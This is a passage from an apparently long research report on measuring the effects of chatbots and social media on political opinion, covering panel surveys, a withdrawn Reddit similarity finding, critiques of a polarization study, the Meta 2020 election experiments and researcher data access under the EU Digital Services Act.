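Most polls question new people each time. If 50% support a carbon tax in March and 50% in September, nobody can tell whether everyone kept their view or a fifth of the population switched in each direction. A panel shows who moved. It also shows where a change in the variety of opinion came from, because

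variance after = variance before + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of starting opinion and change

The covariance is negative when people with extreme opinions tend to move towards the middle. In the first section's converging example, the starting variance is 2, the variance of the changes is 0.5 and the covariance is −1, so the final variance is 0.5.

People answer a little differently from one survey to the next for no particular reason, so someone whose usual answer is 8 may tick 10 one day and will probably answer lower next time. If a researcher follows only the people who first answered 10, they will seem to become more moderate even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this effect, called regression to the mean, by comparing the variance of everyone's answers at both times.

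### Who uses AI, and who answers surveys

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, runs one of the best-known panels. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports its survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Of these, 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. ChatGPT is the most popular, used by 44%. More adults use chatbots to search for information (42%) than to get news (13%). Republicans (49%) and Democrats (50%) are about equally likely to use chatbots, but use differs widely by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over.

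Since people choose whether to use AI, simply comparing users with non-users can be badly misleading. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. They had reported a similar gap for the previous quarter. If the two parties have the same number of workers, Democrats make up about 55% of frequent users and 48% of other workers. On a policy where the parties are 5 points apart on a 0–10 scale, frequent users would then differ from other workers by about 0.3 points, even if AI had never influenced anyone. That is about a third of the shift that Hewitt and colleagues recorded after people discussed a policy with a chatbot.

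Adjusting for other differences between people helps, but the result depends on which differences are included. When Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, the partisan gap in AI use was no longer statistically significant, and when they also controlled for occupation and industry, it reversed. They conclude that the gap reflects where people work and what skills they have more than their politics.

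The mix of users may also change for political reasons. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. If some Democrats stopped using ChatGPT, the average opinion of its users would shift to the right even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers can use a panel to distinguish this from a real change of opinion because it follows people who stop using the product as well as those who start.

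Panels also lose members. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered its recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join, and 40% of the joiners were still active in February 2026. Of the active members Pew invited to this survey, 87% answered. Multiplied together, these figures give a response rate of 3%. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, past vote and many other traits, but it can't weight for traits nobody has measured in the whole population, such as how readily people defer to a chatbot. Dropout can also look like homogenization. If the people at 1 and 5 left the five-person example, the variance would fall from 2 to 0.67 even though nobody had changed their mind.

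Self-reports of AI use are also unreliable, partly because people disagree about what counts. In the Pew survey, 36% said they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% use a chatbot that often. When asked about the AI summaries above search results, 60% said they read them and 10% weren't sure. So at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using chatbots, and a study that counted them as unexposed would underestimate AI's effect. Pew also changed its question between 2024 and 2026, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. The new wording leaves out people who tried one and stopped, so the true growth may be larger than 16 points.

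Finally, other events can change public discussion between surveys. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, tracked how similar comments were in two political Reddit forums around 30 major US political events. Similarity rose in the week of an event and the week after, but the increase had disappeared by the sixth week. The largest jump in the liberal forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. A researcher comparing comments from before and after ChatGPT's launch could easily have mistaken several such jumps for an effect of AI.

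### A year of companion chatbots

Following the same people over time lets researchers rule out constant differences between them, such as upbringing, as explanations, but it doesn't establish what caused what. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They examined whether using chatbots for company predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use.

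The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they later felt. A study with only one of these measures would have missed this difference. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* adds that the analyses were exploratory and all the data were self-reported.

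People's circumstances can also change just as they take up AI. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research on Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people in comparison groups. But in interviews with 18 users of AI companions, many said they had turned to one when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. Comparing users with people who were similar before the break-up can't remove the effect of the break-up itself. The same problem could arise in studying political opinions, for example if people start using a chatbot when they go to university.

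Random assignment solves this, and it can be combined with repeated surveys. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its user, in trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less, but they showed growing signs of attachment and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. A survey taken only on the first day would have recorded their enjoyment but little of the attachment.

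Few panels seem to track both political beliefs and AI use. Pew has recruited new panel members about once a year since 2014, so those who joined before November 2022 and are still active could provide a baseline from before ChatGPT. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, uses repeated Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees, but his data begin in 2023. Using the same panel, Bloom and Makridis find that Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly through 2025 in whether they thought AI might take their jobs, but that a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened by early 2026. However, this is a belief about AI, and the gap could have come from news coverage as easily as from using AI.

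### Two claims about Reddit

Years of political arguments on Reddit are public, so researchers can see what users wrote in 2021 without relying on their memories. By August 2026, researchers had reported two changes in these arguments after ChatGPT's launch. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* that liberals and conservatives had moved further apart but become more civil. Fengming Liu reported that conservatives had started to write more alike while liberals had not.

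In November Liu withdrew his claim. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) repeats every analysis on the same 6,056,593 comments, which 37,231 people posted between 2019 and 2025 in two forums, one for questions to conservatives and one for questions to liberals. Liu originally measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The similarity of two texts was the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

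Each comment's embedding was an average over its words, and averaging makes long comments look alike. The average of two dice rolls could be anything from 1 to 6, but the average of a hundred is nearly always close to 3.5. Liu and Shu showed the effect by cutting 20,000 comments to different lengths. The same comments had an average similarity of 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150 words. That difference is eight times the rise Liu had attributed to AI.

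The artifact then arose in three steps.

1. Comments by conservatives in the conservative forum shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, so their measured similarity fell.
2. After 2022 their length stabilized, and so did the similarity.
3. The statistical model extended the earlier decline as a straight line into 2023–2025. The actual similarity was above the line, and the model counted the difference as a jump after ChatGPT.

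Several checks exposed the mistake, and most of them would suit any study of this kind.

Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, whatever its topic, author or date. Although the replacements matched the originals only in length, they reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When Liu compared comments only with others of similar length, using a model designed to judge similarity of meaning, the jump among conservatives fell from 0.96 to 0.13 standard deviations of the monthly figures before ChatGPT. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller estimate runs from −0.21 to 0.48.

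Comment length fell most steeply before 2021. When the series began in 2021 instead of 2019, the difference between conservatives and liberals was no longer significant, even with the faulty measure.

Liu tested more than 2,000 other dates as the supposed turning point. On the corrected measure, the conservative–liberal difference at ChatGPT's launch was larger than at about 60% of them, so the launch date did not stand out. His first version included a similar test with a similar result, but he kept the claim.

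**Dose response.** If AI were the cause, similarity should rise as more capable models are released. Liu built an index that rose with each of seven releases, and it seemed to fit the similarity data. But when he assigned the same increases to random months, 22% of the resulting indices fitted at least as well.

If AI were pulling people towards a common style, each person's comments should become more typical of their group. They became slightly less typical in three of the four groups and did not change significantly among conservatives in the conservative forum. Following individuals matters because the people in a forum's archive, unlike those in a panel, keep changing. In the conservative forum, people who joined after ChatGPT's launch wrote 73% of the later comments.

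The corrected result does not rule out every effect. Liu calculates that his design could reliably detect a jump of about 0.5 SD in the conservative group, but it could reliably detect a difference between the two groups only if that difference reached 3.5 SD. He can say little, then, about whether AI affected one group more than the other. Liberal and conservative comments did become much more similar between 2019 and 2022, and this change survived the checks. A comparison of 2019 with 2025 would have shown a large convergence, but it was complete before ChatGPT arrived.

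The same mistake may have affected other research. On two technical question-and-answer sites, Liu and Shu found that similarity appeared to jump after ChatGPT because answers got longer. They also list the petition study from the previous section as at risk. Its 23% rise in similarity could partly reflect a change in petition length, though only a reanalysis would show that. Randomized experiments are less vulnerable to this mistake. Liu and Shu re-examined a well-known one, in which writers who received an AI idea produced more similar stories, and still found the effect with all three language models they tried.

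### Did the two sides really move apart?

Wang and colleagues studied political slant on a different forum, r/politics. They scored almost 6.9 million posts and comments from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), according to whether their phrases were more common in speeches by Democrats or Republicans in Congress. They then compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. Relative to the earlier year, liberals moved 0.0030 further left and conservatives 0.0026 further right. Comment length can't explain their main result because they measured slant, not similarity.

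The trouble is that people were classed as liberal or conservative by their average score from June to November 2021, and the last three of those months are also the "before" period of the comparison year. Someone who happened to mention gas prices a few times that autumn would count as a conservative, and would probably sound less conservative in the winter. This is regression to the mean again, and it would move both groups towards the centre in the comparison year even if nobody changed.

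The published estimates fit that explanation closely. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with other dates in place of ChatGPT's launch, and adding up the coefficients gives the approximate change at five dates. Positive numbers mean a move towards the conservative end.

| Change at the end of | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| May 2021, when the labelling period begins | −0.0033 | +0.0018 |
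| November 2021, when it ends | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| May 2022 | +0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT launches | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

Both groups became more partisan when the labelling period began and less so when it ended. Their partisanship barely changed when ChatGPT launched. The reported polarization is the difference between the last row and the third, and nearly all of it comes from the third. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a deviation from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence. Two of their tests with other dates gave effects of about the same size in the opposite direction. That should have been a warning, but they treat the tests as reassuring because none showed polarization beforehand.

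They found the largest effects among people who commented rarely and people with extreme scores. They attribute the effect among rare commenters to greater use of AI, since those people's posts became longer and more predictable. But regression to the mean would produce both patterns, because an average of a few comments is noisier and an extreme average is more likely to be due to chance. Classifying people by their comments from early 2021, outside both comparison periods, would show how much of the effect is real.

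The score is also a weak measure of political position, since its correlation with seven automatic classifiers of political text was never above about 0.03. Wang and colleagues also could not identify AI-written comments with much confidence. They treated the 30% of comments that a detector rated least human as AI-assisted, but the detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample were before ChatGPT. That undermines their proposed mechanism, in which sycophantic AI replies echo the posts they answer.

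Their finding about hostility is more robust. Hostility fell by about 0.004 (0.03 SD) in both groups, and the drop occurred in the ChatGPT year itself. The score comes from an average of word embeddings, so it could depend on comment length, which they did not control for. However, the drop was largest among frequent commenters, whose comments barely changed in length. The timing is a bigger concern, because the US midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's launch and people may have calmed down after the campaign. The tests with other dates covered political position but not hostility.

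Less hostility in comments also doesn't necessarily mean less affective polarization. If conservatives had come to dislike liberals less, hostility should have fallen more in their replies to liberals than in their replies to one another. It fell almost equally, by 0.0055 in replies to liberals and 0.0058 in replies to one another.

### A standing panel

A panel designed for this purpose could avoid many of these problems. It would have to start before a release, because nobody can collect the baseline afterwards.

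1. **Members.** Researchers recruit 30,000 adults from random addresses and add new people every year. Comparing new members with old ones shows whether dropout, or practice with the questions, has affected the results.
2. **Timing.** Each member answers every three months, but a different third of the panel answers each month. Whenever a company releases a model, some members have given their opinions within the past few weeks.
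3. **Opinions.** Everyone answers the same 20 policy questions from 0 to 10, says how certain they are, and rates their warmth towards both parties. There are several questions on each topic, since a single one could mislead, as in the study of loneliness. A few topics are ones that people hardly ever discuss with chatbots. If opinions on those change just as much, AI is probably not the cause.
4. **Reasons.** Members explain two of their answers in their own words, without AI. Researchers count the different arguments and compare only explanations of similar length.
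5. **Deference.** Twice a year, members take the deference test from the first section, including some questions that the AI gets wrong.
6. **Usage.** With members' permission, companies supply the dates, model versions, time spent and broad topics of their conversations. A later section covers the legal routes to such data. Members who refuse still report their own use, so researchers can check how they differ from the rest.

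The same number of minutes with an AI can have very different effects depending on the topic. Half an hour spent debugging code probably affects someone's politics less than half an hour spent discussing immigration. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research in which confiding in a companion chatbot was associated with worse outcomes, although confiding in other people usually helps.

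The panel would still be observational, and a new model has no ordinary users to observe before its release. The company could solve both problems by giving early access to a random half of the panel members who already use its chatbot. If 44% of panel members use ChatGPT, as in Pew's survey, each half would contain about 6,600 people. Eight weeks of early access would produce a forecast, which the company could check against panel data after the general release.

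By the previous section's arithmetic, such a trial could detect an average shift of about 0.02 SD if members' earlier answers predict their later ones as well as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. It would then have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the covert persuasion in that experiment. A difference between the model's effects on Democrats and Republicans would have to be about twice the smallest detectable average shift to be detected. On any one question, the trial could detect a fall in variance of about 7%. Averaging over all 20 questions would allow it to detect a smaller fall, of about 1.5% if the answers to different questions were unrelated, but political opinions tend to be correlated, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

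Giving early access to scattered individuals would not reveal any influence on their friends, and eight weeks is too short to detect slow changes in habit. The previous section's remedies, town lotteries and long-term holdout groups, would work here too, though a lottery would require extra panel members in the towns involved.

The cost is modest by industry standards. Pew pays its panel members between $5 and $15 per survey. At $10 each, surveying 30,000 people four times a year would cost $1.2 million, not including recruitment and staff.

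## The Facebook and Instagram election experiments of 2020

A company would have to cooperate closely with outside researchers to run such a trial, and there is one large precedent. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta (then called Facebook) altered what tens of thousands of consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram, and academics studied whether the users' political attitudes changed. Nearly all the estimated effects on attitudes were close to zero. The results have limits, some of which came from Meta's own decisions during the study.

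### How the partnership worked

Researchers at Meta started the project and approached two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who picked 15 colleagues. In August 2020, Facebook (2020) promised that it would not pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions.

According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed the research questions and designs, and Meta could reject them only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not block a paper because of its findings, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text.

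Meta paid for the project and kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it, but they never had individual users' records on their own computers. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. The academics took no money from Meta for the project, although several had received grants or fees from it for other work.

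Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with him about his conclusions. Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not want the partnership to become a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

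In one of Wagner's examples, some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta would only let them vary or switch off existing ones. In another, a team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, since another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

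Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. The recommendation may have been innocent, since randomized experiments were also the quickest to analyse. Still, the first headlines were largely about Facebook not being the problem. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, then described the papers as further evidence that its platforms alone do little to cause polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

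### What the trials found

Facebook normally ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead from 24 September to 23 December 2020. UT Austin's figures imply that these users spent about 21% less time on the platform than the control group. On Facebook, they saw 43% less uncivil content but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

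The same researchers also led a trial that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut the share of political news by more than half, and participants knew less about the news afterward but were no less polarized.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea on 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook showed fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Less than half of the difference was made up by posts from the other side, and the rest by posts from sources without a clear leaning. When users in the treated group did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it than users in the control group.

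None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. However, 0.12 SD is more than three times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so Nyhan and colleagues could have missed an effect that small on some measures.

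*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including the control groups. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced political ads with other ads in the treated users' feeds. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Removing political ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or trust in the election, and the researchers could rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations on polarization and knowledge.

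One likely reason is that campaigns mostly showed ads to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. The ads may still have been useful to those who bought them, because an effect too small to detect in a trial of this size can matter in a close election. The estimates are compatible with anything up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent, while an earlier study of television ads found about 6.

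*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reported a trial that cut exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. The reduction had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of such content before.

The 70% cut removed few posts because most people saw little from untrustworthy sources to begin with. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, notes that the trial removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers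 flagged. The trial therefore shows that removing repeatedly flagged sources for three months changed little, but it is much weaker evidence about misleading content in general.

#### Paying people to leave

The account-deactivation trial made the largest change, because it removed the whole platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay off for one week, so the two groups differed by five weeks of use.

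Leaving Facebook reduced people's political activity by 0.167 standard deviations (SD), mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. They also became worse at recognizing real news events, by 0.098 SD. They may have become slightly better at spotting false stories, but that result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

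Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. Neither change was significant after the same correction. For issue polarization, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote within the sample by about 1.2 percentage points, but this estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set in advance.

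An earlier trial of the same kind, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. The 2020 experiment did not reproduce this result, even though it studied the same platform. The researchers suggest that voters in 2020 heard so much about politics elsewhere that losing one source made less difference, or that the two surveys asked about different issues.

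### Sixty-three emergency changes

While the trials were running, Meta was also changing the ordinary feed. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many of them intended to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this omission may have misled readers, because the control group was using a feed that Meta had temporarily changed to reduce misinformation.

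Bagchi and colleagues could not observe the trial's control group, so they used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links across all of Facebook. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was around 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Of the trial's 91 days, 51 fell on or after 3 November, so the control group probably saw a similar fall for more than half the trial.

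The critique matters most for the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. In the trial, untrustworthy content made up a 41% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% from 3 November onwards and did not affect the chronological feed, the difference without them would have been about 32%. If they had the same effect throughout the trial, the difference without them would have been 22%.

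By this rough calculation, the algorithm would still have had an advantage without the measures, but a smaller one. The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy, while the trial counted all posts from repeat offenders. A surge of rumours after the election could also have hidden a larger effect of the measures.

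Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that replacing the standard feed with something other than a chronological one might have produced different results. This answers only part of the criticism, because Bagchi and colleagues object that the standard feed itself changed. A stronger defence is that Guess and colleagues assigned people to the two feeds at random. Both groups lived through the same election and aftermath, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of what a chronological feed did that autumn, compared with the feed Meta was running at the time.

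The trial can't show how a chronological feed would compare with Facebook's usual one, because the ranked feed contained unusually little misinformation at the time. If misinformation polarizes people, this would have made the chronological feed look worse by comparison and could have hidden a benefit. In another trial, removing most untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect on attitudes, which suggests that any such distortion was small. But that trial took place over the same months, so its control group had the same temporarily cleaned feed.

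The like-minded trial has the same problem, because it continued until 23 December. The treatment periods in the deactivation and advertising trials ended on 3 November, so the changes that Bagchi and colleagues detected came too late to affect them much. Some measures may have begun earlier, though. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes another paper from the project, which found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election and attributed the drop to the emergency measures.

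Meta disrupted the advertising trial more openly. The researchers had planned to continue it into December, but on 4 November Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political ads to anyone, so there was nothing left to compare.

The academics had registered their plans before the data were available, so they couldn't quietly change their analysis to suit the results. Meta didn't have to register changes to its algorithm, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 measures took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows it is under study could improve its product while the study runs. They do not show that Meta did this, and the unrest after the election gave it an obvious reason to act. But outsiders couldn't have told whether Meta was responding to the unrest or to the study. A dated public list of changes would have solved much of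 this problem.

### When everyone's feed changes

Each trial changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so interference is a problem here too. According to Iyer, people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds. Allcott and colleagues warn in the deactivation paper that closing Facebook could change what news outlets cover, whereas paying a few thousand people to leave it could not.

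In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues more broadly that ranking gives some messages more attention, people who post learn what spreads, and over time the supply of posts changes for everyone. Suppose a politician finds that insults reach twice as many people as policy proposals. If Facebook gives 10,000 of its 231 million American users a chronological feed, the politician has no reason to stop insulting people, and those 10,000 users will go on reading the insults. If everyone got a chronological feed, insults might lose that advantage. The trials estimated what happens when one person leaves the ranked feed, and the effect of removing it for everyone could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

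The participants were also unusual. Researchers advertised the feed experiments to 14.6 million users, and 1.3% agreed to take part. The final sample for the Facebook deactivation trial was about 0.2% of the people invited. The researchers weighted the results to resemble Facebook's users in politics, activity on the platform and other respects, but people who would give up Facebook for $150 may be less attached to it than those who refused.

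### Years of exposure

Facebook was 16 years old in 2020. If it had polarized its users, much of the damage could have happened already, and a few weeks of a different feed might not undo it.

The deactivation paper cites an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, long before Facebook existed. Even if Facebook were now responsible for all of that growth, which is implausible, it would add only about 0.005 SD over three months. The trial of like-minded sources was unusually sensitive, but the smallest effect on affective polarization it could reliably detect was 0.019 SD. So even if its new feed had completely stopped Facebook from adding to polarization for three months, the trial would probably have detected no effect.

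Multiplying the short-term estimates to cover longer periods would be equally wrong. If every five weeks on Facebook added 0.031 SD to affective polarization and none of it faded, a year would add about 0.32 SD, roughly 15 times the national trend, so either most of the effect fades or the estimate is too high.

Other evidence on long exposure is mixed. Nyhan and colleagues found that their treatment worked no differently on people who had joined Facebook earlier. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined two panel surveys with records of people's online activity and found no significant link between using any of four platforms and getting worse at telling true claims from false ones. But the study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges found harm to mental health that seemed to grow with time. Clementson cites a 2026 experiment on X in which the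 ranked feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. The 2020 results therefore can't be generalized to all platforms and periods.

When the first papers came out, Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the trials might have been too short, that the platforms had already been around too long, or that people had many other sources of information.

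### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot trials can have the same problem with the comparison group. A company may have good reason to change a chatbot's system prompt during a trial, for example if the old version starts giving dangerous medical advice. If it fixes only the old version or only the new one, the comparison changes partway through.

Such changes are easier to detect in a chatbot than in a feed. Nobody can replay someone's Facebook feed from October 2020 under a different algorithm without knowing every post that was available at the time. Researchers could test both versions of a chatbot with the daily output tests suggested earlier. The company could still treat the testers' accounts differently, so the questions would have to come from accounts that look like ordinary users'. The company should also publish a dated list of changes, including those to search tools and memory.

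The problem of supply applies only partly to chatbots. A post that does well on Facebook can reach millions of people, but a chatbot's answer to one person does not immediately change what it tells the next. A trial that randomizes individuals should therefore miss less of a chatbot's effect in the first few weeks. Over the following months, the feedback loops described earlier may develop, and publishers may start writing in the style chatbots tend to quote. An eight-week trial before release would miss nearly all of this.

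Chatbot trials have the clear advantage of being able to add something new. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced people's exposure to like-minded posts instead of increasing it, and they note that the effects of reducing and increasing exposure may not mirror each other. A trial of an unreleased chatbot gives people the product that the company is deciding whether to release. Like the Facebook trials, however, it cannot show what participants would have thought without the technology.

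Another null result on political attitudes would not be surprising. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and politics is about as rare in conversations with Claude. But the main outcomes in 2020 included polarization, knowledge and turnout. The trials did not test whether people had come to rely on the platform's judgement in place of their own, or whether they gave a narrower range of reasons for their views, and a chatbot may be more likely to have these effects.

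The first papers came out in July 2023, nearly three years after the election, and the one on untrustworthy sources came out almost six years after it. By then Meta had ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the researchers acknowledged that the intervention they had tested was no longer possible there. AI companies replace their models much faster than these papers were published. To inform a release, a chatbot trial would need its surveys, analysis code and data access ready before the first participant received the new model.

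## Access to company data and the duty to assess risks

The academics who studied Facebook and Instagram in 2020 needed Meta's agreement. When a company refuses, researchers can collect data from its users or rely on a law that requires the company to share its records. The most ambitious such law is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules will soon apply to ChatGPT.

### Five years of disputes over access

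In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran a project called the Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers had installed the project's browser extension, which copied the political ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they were shown each ad. Facebook said that the extension collected data without permission and that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to act. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for research in the public interest. Without their accounts, the researchers could no longer use Facebook's data tools to check whether its public archive of political ads was complete, and they could not continue their work on vaccine misinformation.

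Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Academics had been able to collect up to 10 million tweets a month and search the whole archive. Reuters reported in November 2023 that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Studying how an argument spreads through a whole network became very expensive, because it requires nearly every post by everyone in the network. Berjawi and colleagues could test their simulation on Twitter networks from 2020, but few universities could have afforded to collect similar networks from the 2024 election.

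CrowdTangle showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading fastest. Meta closed it in August 2024, twelve weeks before the US presidential election, and most newsrooms could no longer follow a rumour across thousands of pages as it spread. The company offered a replacement, but mainly to academics and non-profits, who had to apply.

By then the DSA already required X to give qualified researchers access to its public data. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, fined X €120 million. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* attributes €40 million of that to obstructing researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had restricted who was eligible, reviewed applications slowly, set tight quotas and banned scraping (automatically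 collecting data from web pages). Researchers whom X turned away therefore could not collect the data themselves without breaking its terms of service.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, although the board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient. The plan includes free data access, faster screening and an end to the contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out, so the changes may not be complete until nearly four years after X ended free access.

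Chatbot researchers have never had the kind of archive that social media researchers lost. CrowdTangle and Twitter's research access provided public posts, but ChatGPT's conversations are private.

### Research without the company's consent

Researchers can still get data from users who agree to share it. A browser extension like the one at New York University records what appears in the browser, but misses what people read in phone apps. Users can also download their records and donate them. ChatGPT lets people export their conversation history, and EU data protection law entitles them to a copy of their personal data. Donation is the most direct way to get usage records for the standing panel proposed earlier, because it needs only the members' permission.

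Donated chat histories could provide plenty of data. If 13,200 members of a 30,000-person panel use ChatGPT and a fifth of them donate eight weeks of history, the 2,640 donors would supply about 211,000 conversations, assuming ten a week each. About 12,000 of those would touch on politics or social issues if the rate matches the one Anthropic found for Claude. But people with embarrassing conversations are less likely to donate, and people who distrust researchers presumably are too. Researchers also can't tell from a donated history what the system prompt was or whether the company had put the user in an A/B test.

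Researchers can also use browser extensions to run experiments. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, their extension moved hostile political posts up or down in the users' feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, and X couldn't choose which feature they tested.

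Researchers who want this freedom with chatbots can build their own assistant on a commercial model, as Velez and colleagues did, or question the public version from test accounts. But none of these methods works on a model the company has not released. Nobody outside the company has conversations with it to donate, and an extension can't record a product its users don't have. Measuring the effects before deployment therefore requires either the company's cooperation or a legal duty.

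### The duty to assess risks under the DSA

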